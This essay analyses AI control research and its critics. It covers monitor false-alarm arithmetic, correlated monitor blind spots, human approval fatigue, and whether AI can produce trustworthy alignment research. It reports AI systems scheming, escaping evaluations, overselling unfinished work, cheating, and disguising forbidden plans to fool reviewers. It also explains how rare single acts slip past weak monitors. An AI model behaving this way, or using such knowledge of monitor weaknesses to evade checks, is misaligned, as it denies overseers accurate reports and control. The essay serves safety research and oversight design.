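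Several of Habryka's objections are practical. Control aims to get useful work out of models that may be hostile, and more capable models do more useful work, so the people practising it will keep wanting to build stronger ones. Habryka expected companies to use controlled models mainly to speed up AI development, which would leave less time for safety research. He also doubted that the models would help anyone agree on a slowdown, because the people with the earliest access to a powerful model would have strong incentives to oppose a slowdown and could use the model to do so.

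The disagreement was sharpest over what happens after a company catches a model misbehaving. Habryka expected that airtight evidence would be hard to produce and that commercial incentives would still push the company to keep going. Researchers could already make models behave like schemers with the right prompt, so he didn't expect another example to bring drastic regulation. A company that still needed the model's work would train it to stop trying to escape, which might make it scheme more skilfully.

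Greenblatt accepted that using controlled models to speed up AI development could make control research harmful on balance, but he did not see this as a reason for a company to go without control. Measures that stop a model from escaping don't obviously help anyone build a stronger one. He would have preferred immediate, serious limits on scaling, if achievable. To avoid training a model to hide its behaviour better, he suggested training the monitor to recognise that behaviour but not training the model, at least until the company had a much better monitor.

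He also worried about companies that don't understand how much vigilance control demands. He hoped that third parties would enforce safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. To keep staff alert, a company could plant outputs that should be reported in about 1 per cent of employees' interactions with AI, and check that employees reported them. He called continuing to use obviously scheming models "dubious" on both moral and safety grounds, but said it might be necessary. A saner company would pause, study what had happened and continue only once it had a credible way to prevent it.

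Most of these answers describe what a company could do and give little reason to expect that it will. Redwood Research's own writings acknowledge this. *Catching AIs red-handed* proposes that developers stop using a model after catching it trying to escape, and anticipates the complaint that this is an "absurdly weak" request. Yet Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* says that researchers must plan for developers who knowingly deploy scheming models. Shlegeris defined a careful company as one that wants less than a 1 per cent chance of its AIs escaping in the first year, and less than 5 per cent if a model tries fairly hard. He thought developers probably would not hold themselves to this standard.

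Outside enforcement is the strongest answer because it would change the company's incentives instead of relying on its good sense. A modest form of outside scrutiny already exists. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and much private information about how they monitored those models. But any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant. An enforcer would need the power to publish such material and to stop a deployment without the company's consent.

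The incentive argument also leaves out some commercial pressure in favor of control, since customers dislike agents that delete their files. Google DeepMind built a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, and Shah and Flynn give unintentional data deletion as an example of a problem it helps the company respond to. Companies could pay for much of the equipment that control needs for commercial reasons alone. They are less likely to pay for the extra sensitivity required to catch a model that hides what it is doing, because customers never see the attacks that such a monitor would stop.

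### Containment without detection

AI companies moved quickly to tighten security when agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. Ritika Verma, of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, had helped write a report earlier that year on the warning signs of lost control, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). In December, her *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI could do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

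Some forms of containment are valuable because they work even when nobody is watching. For example, an agent on a machine with no network connection can't send the model's weights to an outside server. But a company can apply containment only to the agents it knows about and the routes it has thought of. If an agent starts another copy of itself on a forgotten machine, the restrictions on the original don't apply to the copy. RAND adds that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

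Verma's argument also weakens the assumption that the six conditions are independent. An attentive reviewer, a manager with the power to stop a run and a fast response all depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. If detection fails, those three fail too, however well the company has arranged them. A company that responds to an incident only by tightening its restrictions may therefore have improved the easiest safeguard to improve, but still be unable to tell whether the new restrictions are working.

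### What would refute the doubt

Companies could test this doubt by planting harmful actions in their agents' real traffic, at times and places that the reviewers don't know, and counting how many are stopped in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar test, which would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, as well as the full delay between an action and its repair. Such a count measures the combined chance directly, so nobody has to estimate six separate chances or assume that they are independent.

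GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish most of the figures needed to judge their monitoring: the share of model output they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their after-the-event monitoring, and outsiders can't judge its overall effectiveness from what they have released. For example, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a simulated attack, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it.

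The practical doubt would be much weaker if several companies stopped, say, 98 of every 100 planted attacks, month after month, including in the weeks before a big release and after a change of tools, when sceptics expect the system to break. Planted attacks can't test Habryka's argument about incentives, because they don't require the company to give up a valuable model. Evidence against it would have to come from a company that caught such a model attempting serious harm and stopped using it while its rivals kept using theirs. Conversely, if companies kept finding that most planted attacks got through for mundane reasons, after years of trying to fix the problems, it would be hard to keep blaming insufficient effort.

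So far, the evidence that control is hard and costly is stronger than the evidence that it is infeasible. When Shah made his exception for after-the-event monitoring in early 2025, he was imagining something a hard-pressed safety team might manage. By June 2026, a prototype at his own laboratory had reviewed a million coding tasks. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. This is only moderately reassuring about the safeguards, because METR's explanation was that the agents lacked the means, and it expected that limit to loosen substantially within months.

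Competition can also push a company to drop a safeguard that it has ample resources to maintain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good control adds two weeks to each release and that a company makes six releases a year. If it is the only developer to accept the delay, it falls twelve weeks behind its competitors in a year, and its managers will be under pressure to decide that the next model is probably safe enough without the extra two weeks. A rule that bound every developer would remove this disadvantage, although each release would still take two weeks longer.

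## The case that control addresses the wrong problem

Companies could overcome all these practical difficulties and still be little safer if the models they control are not the main danger. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025). Wentworth divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies have early transformatively useful AI, roughly as capable as a person. In the second, they have superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves several hard technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

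Redwood Research hopes that early AI, kept under control, will do much of this work. Wentworth points out that the plan can fail even if the AI never tries to harm anyone, because the AI also has to get the answers right. He accepts 2 to 20 per cent as a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the risk comes from the stronger AI that follows.

### Mistakes that nobody intended

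In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks its AI how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone, and its members have only worked on weaker models. They believe the answer, and the company goes ahead. By the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late to correct. A monitor looking for sabotage would have nothing to flag, because the AI only did what the team asked.

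The team could take sensible precautions and still go wrong. If the researchers ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal, it may respond with reassuring arguments that have fatal gaps, because it is easier to convince a few particular people than to solve the problem. The proposal may be wrong even if the team inspects the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming. An AI that has learned to please people may also find clever reasons why the researchers' favourite ideas will work.

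In other versions of the story, the company's leaders never ask the alignment team to work on superintelligence, or want the team only for appearances, or adopt a simplified version of its solution that doesn't work. One commenter objected that these are leadership failures, which no technical research can fix and which threaten all safety research equally. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding makes an organisation's job much easier. Electrical engineering is well understood, so officials can base regulations on its models and average engineers can work in it without fooling themselves.

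That is a fair answer, but it extends the complaint beyond control, and Wentworth agrees that several other kinds of safety research have the same weakness to some extent. A funder who accepted the argument would therefore have reason to move money from control only to projects that help people understand or check the alignment of much stronger AI.

Adding more stages doesn't remove the difficulty. If there are five generations of AI between the first useful one and superintelligence, each has to get the next to do sound alignment research, and people have to start the chain correctly. Defenders of control reply that early AI only has to help build successors that are as trustworthy as human safety researchers and good enough to replace them, not align a superintelligence itself. This makes the first link of Wentworth's chain much easier, but people would still have to judge whether the successors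 met both standards.

### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris commented on the essay that it was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he found it "very unconvincing" as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20 per cent of all safety research effort. He said that stopping early AI from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale seemed robustly good, and that people who wanted to ignore the problem should have to justify doing so.

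Shlegeris admitted that he had never justified in detail a numerical estimate of control's importance. To do so, he would have to forecast, for example, whether an escaped AI might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided. If it could, a failure in the first stage would also increase the danger in the second, so Wentworth's two stages would be less separate than they look.

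Shlegeris also said that control research includes getting useful work out of models that are scheming against their developers. He said researchers had so far concentrated on preventing sudden catastrophes, mainly because that is technically simpler, and he hoped to do more on useful work. He supported research on getting good work out of models that are not scheming, but did not count it as control. Wentworth's main worry therefore lies outside the field as Shlegeris defines it. Control can still be one part of a larger programme, as Shlegeris presents it, but researchers outside the field have to address Wentworth's worry.

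About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their real disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. In an earlier exchange, Wentworth had given several reasons: the critical AI systems may arrive before there are huge numbers of models as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, the models may not scheme by default, they may fail to cooperate with one another, and simply reading their chains of thought may work well enough. Shlegeris thought it "crazy" to suppose it wouldn't matter whether huge numbers of such models were scheming.

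Wentworth's point about chains of thought partly supports the case for control, because reading a model's reasoning is itself a control measure. If it works well enough, control may need little new research, but companies still have to read the reasoning and act on it. The argument is therefore stronger against spending on control research than against using control.

### A calculation with two stages

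Another commenter on Wentworth's essay assigned made-up numbers to the two stages, assuming a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the early stage and a 99 per cent risk in the later one. Humanity has to survive both, so its chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk, the chance of survival rises to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 per cent. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the later risk from 99 to 98 per cent, the chance rises to 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8 per cent.

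Alignment therefore gains eighteen times as much as control. The commenter still concluded that both were excellent uses of money, since even 0.05 per cent of humanity's future is worth far more than a billion dollars, and said that the model was not really a case against control research. That is right if there is money for both, but if researchers have to choose, the same numbers support Wentworth's argument.

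The result depends heavily on the assumed later risk of 99 per cent. Halving the early risk multiplies the overall chance of survival by about 1.06 whatever the later risk, which adds almost nothing when that chance is already close to zero. If the later risk is instead 30 per cent, the chance of surviving both stages is 63 per cent. Halving the early risk then adds 3.5 percentage points, while cutting the later risk by one point, to 29 per cent, adds only 0.9. On these assumptions, control improves the chance of survival more whenever the later risk is below 82 per cent.

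But there is no good reason to think a billion dollars cuts the risk by exactly one percentage point whatever the starting level. The commenter's own rule was that it roughly doubles the *odds* of surviving a stage. Cutting the risk from 99 to 98 per cent does that, since the odds of survival rise from 1:99 to 2:98. If the risk at the later stage is 30 per cent, the odds of survival are 7:3, and doubling them to 14:3 cuts the risk to about 18 per cent. The table gives the chance of surviving both stages under each rule.

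| Later risk | No extra spending | Early risk halved | Later risk cut by one point | Later odds of survival doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 63% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 74.1% |

If money doubles the odds of getting through a stage safely, it does more good in the riskier stage. Even when the later risk is 30 per cent, spending on alignment does about three times as much good as spending on control, down from eighteen times. A person can therefore be fairly optimistic about superintelligence and still agree with Wentworth's priorities. Spending on control does more good if the early stage is riskier or if the same money improves the odds much more there.

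The model also assumes that spending on control has no effect on the later stage, but Redwood hopes the controlled AI's safety research will make that stage safer. With the 99 per cent figure, control would match the 1.8 per cent from alignment spending if that research cut the later risk to about 98.1 per cent. That is nearly the same later-stage benefit as spending on alignment directly would produce.

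Success with early AI could instead raise the later risk by making the company overconfident. If that risk rose from 99 to just 99.1 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to about 0.86 per cent, lower than with no spending on control. If the later risk started at 30 per cent, it would have to rise to nearly 34 per cent before control did net harm. People who are very pessimistic about superintelligence should therefore worry most about false reassurance, which is what Wentworth emphasises.

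### Accidents as warnings

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, had earlier made a more general version of the argument that stronger safeguards at OpenAI would have prevented a useful warning. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), which he called mostly a guess about what will happen, he argued that control matters little if alignment is going well. If alignment is failing, control may prevent the medium-sized accidents that would have alarmed people, but not the largest disasters. He argued that society already has many defences against a single agent taking power, and compared this to the difficulty of overthrowing the Chinese government. He expects that, without control, these defences would stop most of the AI systems that control would have stopped, and that the public would see it happen.

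Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not the flood expected every fifty. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He exempts containment based on formal methods or theory, which he thinks is more likely to keep working as AI gets stronger, but his objection still applies to most black-box control.

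A control researcher replied that looking for misbehaviour should produce evidence sooner than waiting for it to cause damage. An AI seeking power, he said, might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, sabotage the company's work, manipulate people or escape. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice any of these except an escape, so if the company didn't catch the others, probably nobody would. Even an escaped AI would probably avoid obvious damage until it had a real chance of success.

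Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team that catches a model knows about the danger, but the public may hear only that the company's safety systems worked as designed. Even where experts already knew about faults in aircraft, governments regulated aviation because people died in crashes. He also thinks that seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it visibly, and that even quite clever AI would make mistakes. His example was Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot. Sydney alarmed people outside the AI companies, but proper control measures would probably have kept them from seeing it. His critic doubted that Sydney had much effect on how society responded.

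Control could lower the overall chance of survival if it prevents accidents that would have led people to reduce later risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the later risk is 30 per cent, and that without control there is a 40 per cent chance of a medium-sized accident, which would frighten people into halving that risk. The later risk then averages 24 per cent. If the early risk is 4 per cent, the overall chance of survival is about 73 per cent. If control halves the early risk but also prevents every accident, and nobody hears about the attempts it stopped, the later risk is 30 per cent again and the chance of survival falls to about 69 per cent.

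Now suppose that control catches a model misbehaving 60 per cent of the time, because it also finds misbehaviour that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A caught attempt frightens people less than an accident, so it cuts the later risk only to 20 per cent. The average later risk is 24 per cent again, and the chance of survival rises to about 74 per cent. Whether control helps depends on how often it produces evidence and how seriously people take that evidence. A company can improve both by recording and publishing what it catches, so Kulveit's argument is a better case against secrecy than against control.

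The argument also has implications that most people would reject. Kulveit's critic asked whether he would favour letting anyone download AI capable of automating whole fields of research, since this would cause even more accidents. Another commenter thought it wrong to leave people unprotected from a flood today because they might build in the wrong place tomorrow. Kulveit said he was not advocating deliberate accidents. He was right, though, that weak AI can cause public trouble before it has any chance of taking over, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did in 2026.

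### Why AI's safety research is hard to check

Wentworth's objection is much weaker if people can tell good safety research from bad, because controlled AI could then reduce the later risk. If they can't, a company may control its AI perfectly and still use it to produce flawed research faster.

Shlegeris described a simple check for lies. A company asks an AI a question whose numerical answer would take a person eight hours to work out, has the AI justify its reasoning, then asks again in different words. Shlegeris thought that even von Neumann would struggle to give consistent explanations leading to the same wrong answer. Wentworth disagreed, because the typical falsehood is a natural mistake that the reader would also make, or a wrong view that most experts hold, rather than a random number. An AI could easily give that answer twice, and in many cases would do so by default, since human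 graders had rewarded it for agreeing with the experts. Wentworth didn't claim that the problem was very hard, but thought that solving it would take more than asking twice.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI have since developed this worry in much more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They set scheming aside and ask what else could go wrong, focusing on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again. In alignment, one mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone had a chance to correct the mistake.

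Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be unlike any mistake a person would make. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. AI can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

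A company could also reach a false conclusion from research that contains no errors, and checking each paper separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being a schemer before anyone studies it. Researchers then write ten papers, each doubling the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 2 per cent, roughly eighty times as high.

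In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt reported similar problems from his own use of AI. He found that Anthropic's models often oversold their work, played down problems and said they had finished when they hadn't, mostly on large tasks that a program can't easily check. Having a second copy of the AI review the work helped, but the reviewer was easy to fool. Runs in which the AI cheated sometimes looked better than other runs despite achieving less. Yet when Greenblatt asked the AI whether it had followed all its instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't.

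That last detail suggests that the models weren't planning to deceive. Greenblatt didn't think they were sabotaging his work on purpose, and blamed training that had rewarded them for appearing to succeed. This explanation fits Wentworth's picture of present AI better than that of a careful schemer, although Greenblatt also thinks that the same kind of training could eventually produce schemers. He gave a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

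### What automated researchers can already do

Some safety research is much easier to check than this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. People judge "number-go-up" research by whether a score improves. In normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but new predictions and results gradually expose errors. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning for AI that doesn't exist yet, they can do little to check the work except think and argue. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds and worries most about the third.

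The best evidence on research whose results can be scored comes from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate program and then tried again. A further test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement carried over to new material.

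The agents improved the models on all ten problems, and the leading methods beat the untrained models on the hidden tests. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

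In the contest, people submitted one idea at a time and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

They also tried something closer to Redwood's plan, in which a weaker AI works on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best result scored 65 per cent in an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's own training. This is impressive for so little time and only about 2,400 training examples, though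 Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of audit that produced the score.

Even though the agents' work was scored, people had to watch for shortcuts. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Monitoring agents and keeping test data out of their reach are ordinary control measures, and here they helped make the research credible. Control and good alignment research are less separate in practice than in Wentworth's argument.

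The scores also did not reflect a decline in the models' ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every run passed. The study reports these drops, but a company that looked only at whether each method had passed would not have known about them.

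### Problems without a score

Success on these ten problems is weak evidence about the problems that worry Wentworth, because someone had already defined success for these ten. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and a second version of their paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

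Results don't always carry over even to closely related problems. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which its agents beat two of its researchers, who had spent seven days on the task. The agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the available improvement when Anthropic tried it on mathematics, but only 47 per cent on computer code. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared when Anthropic tested the approach on a production model, although the test used only one simple evaluation. Anthropic said the problem suited automation unusually well because it had a single objective measure of success.

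Choosing which research to do is harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had clear preferences. They estimated that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model they tested agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most models did little better than chance. The researchers themselves agreed only 53 per cent of the time before Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals and set aside the less confident judgements. A company can't easily train an AI to have good research judgement if its own experts disagree about what good judgement is.

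Finding errors in finished research looks more promising. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. These results suggest that AI could help people check AI's work, but they don't prove that AI reviews better than people, because the figures come from different papers and different errors, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

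All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. This is worrying given Greenblatt's experience, because an AI that oversells its work often does so by leaving out what it failed to do.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their judgments didn't overlap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in their criticisms 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of people. Litvak's pooled result was better partly because only one system had to find an error. But a panel that votes on whether research is sound needs most of its members to be right, so it fails if most of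 them miss the same flaw.

Reviewers do better when they can see how the AI did the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. They were right 53.7 per cent of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5 per cent with the working files as well. A company that practises black-box control already records what its agents do, so it would have many of these files, but somebody would still have to check them for honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

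For now, people also have to stay closely involved. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 103 teams checked whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI succeeded 94 per cent of the time, teams assisted by AI 91 per cent, and teams led by AI about 37 per cent. AI may improve quickly at this kind of checking, because there is a right answer to train on, but it is less clear that the skill would extend to conceptual research.

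In response, Carlsmith proposes automating the easier research first and using it to improve how people check the rest. For example, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach those results. They could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. If non-experts did well across many fields, Wentworth's objection would be considerably weaker. The tests would be less informative about superintelligence itself, because researchers don't yet have answers they could withhold from the AI.

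Scheming makes all of this harder. People often trust a colleague's work partly because they believe the colleague is trying to get it right. If an AI may be scheming, a reviewer has to look for deliberate errors as well as honest ones. The AI may also hold back its best ideas, which no review of its finished work would reveal. Carlsmith thinks it is possible to get safe, expert-level alignment research from a schemer, but he calls the prospect "quite scary" and says it would probably require strong ways of checking the research itself. Control can stop such an AI from escaping while it works, but the company still needs people who can tell whether the work is good.

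## Whether rare harmful actions can be found with limited human attention

A company that runs many agents can have people review very little of their work, so it relies on monitors to pick out the actions that people should see. When harmful actions are rare, most of what even a very good monitor picks out will be harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and that ten of them are harmful. The monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful actions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9.5 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. The reviewers therefore get about 1,010 alarms, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are real.

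If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the reviewers need about 84 hours a day. That requires ten or eleven people working eight-hour shifts without a break, seven days a week. Each person would review 96 alarms per shift, of which about one would be real.

Even if a monitor caught every harmful action, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would still be real. The false alarm rate matters much more. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless actions.

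### Adding a second check

The company could run a second check on the 1,010 alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose this check keeps 95 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. About nine real alarms and ten false ones would remain, and reading them would take about an hour and a half instead of 84 hours. But overall detection would fall from 95 per cent to about 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.95), because the second check would dismiss some of the harmful actions that the first one caught.

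A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The 1,000 false alarms are the most suspicious-looking harmless actions out of a million, such as an agent deleting a large folder because an engineer asked it to. A check that clears 99 per cent of ordinary harmless actions may clear far fewer of these. If the second check also flags half of them, about 500 false alarms remain. The reviewers again have 42 hours of work a day, and fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are real.

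Shared mistakes also affect how many attacks the checks miss. In the arrangement above, the second check is run only on actions the first one flagged, so it can't catch attacks the first one missed. A company more worried about misses could run both checks on every action and raise an alarm if either flagged it. If each check misses 5 per cent of harmful actions, independently of the other, only 0.25 per cent get past both, but the company gets about 11,000 false alarms a day. If both checks miss exactly the same actions, the company still has those false alarms to deal with and misses 5 per cent of harmful actions.

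Language models tend to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families on the same claims. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25.

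If two monitors each missed 5 per cent of attacks and their misses had the same correlation, about 1.4 per cent of attacks would get past both, nearly six times as many as if their misses were independent. When the researchers used a white-box method, reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers, shared acceptance of false claims fell to 9.1 per cent, but only because this method was more accurate. Its errors were at least as correlated. The study tested models on judging claims rather than watching agents, so its figures are only a rough guide to how two monitors would behave.

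Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a program approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent.

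Both stages use the same model and almost the same input, so they are far from independent. The second stage still removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, apparently because it had time to reason. Two similar checks can therefore save a company a lot of labour, but the company has less reason to expect the second to catch a kind of attack that the first misses.

A false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would produce 4,000 false alarms in a million actions. Anthropic keeps most of these away from people by sending each refusal back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the job. The user hears about the refusals only after three in a row or twenty in a session. This works well for an agent that has misread its instructions. But a company that suspected its agent of scheming would want someone to look at the first refusal, and would have to pay for the reviewer's time.

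The invented figure of ten harmful actions a day also makes the reviewers' task look too easy. If scheming agents attempted something harmful once a year, the two checks in the example would still send about ten false alarms a day. The reviewers would read about 3,650 false alarms for each real alarm, and many would leave the job without ever seeing a real attack.

### One decisive act or many small ones

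A weak monitor can be good enough against an agent that has to misbehave often. Suppose the monitor has a 30 per cent chance of detecting each harmful act. If the agent has to act ten times, the chance of catching it at least once is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10), but if it has to act only once, the chance is 30 per cent.

An agent that wanted to slow down a safety project might have to spoil many experiments, but on average it would get away with only a little over two acts of sabotage before the monitor caught one. The project could probably survive that. Copying the model's weights to an outside server, however, might take only one success.

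The 97 per cent figure holds only if the monitor has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each act. A 30 per cent detection rate could also mean that the monitor always detects three methods out of ten and never detects the other seven. An agent that kept using one of those seven could then act a thousand times without being detected. Varying the checks also helps with this problem, as does an occasional close look by someone who isn't relying on the monitor.

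Random spot checks are also much more likely to catch frequent misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour. If people carefully read a random 1 per cent of all actions and always recognise a harmful one, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 300 times, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one that misbehaves once. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that a limited amount of expensive oversight is probably enough to prevent harm in the average case, but may not prevent serious harm from rare failures.

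To catch single actions that could do irreversible damage, a company does better to list the kinds of action that could do it and have people check every action of those kinds. If 200 of the million daily actions were on the list, checking them at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, or a day's work for two people. The company wouldn't need a monitor to find these actions, but the list would have to be complete.

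### What people do when asked to approve

So far the reviewers in the example have reached the right verdict every time. Real people often don't.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent in a test environment and approve or refuse its commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. They refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

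In the same data, the testers added little to the automated check. They stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, while auto mode stopped 800 that they approved. Auto mode missed 116 commands in all, so the testers caught about 5 per cent of its misses, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

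Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code. Developers might take more care with a command that could wreck their own project. Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of permission requests in ordinary use, but this is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is better evidence, because every command in that comparison was dangerous.

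In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions and asked the participant about only ten, including all seven that overstepped. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

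People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the oversteps, and people with AI screening approved 46 per cent. Those who had written rules approved 67 per cent of the oversteps they were asked about, largely because they had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then said yes when asked. All three groups felt about equally in control.

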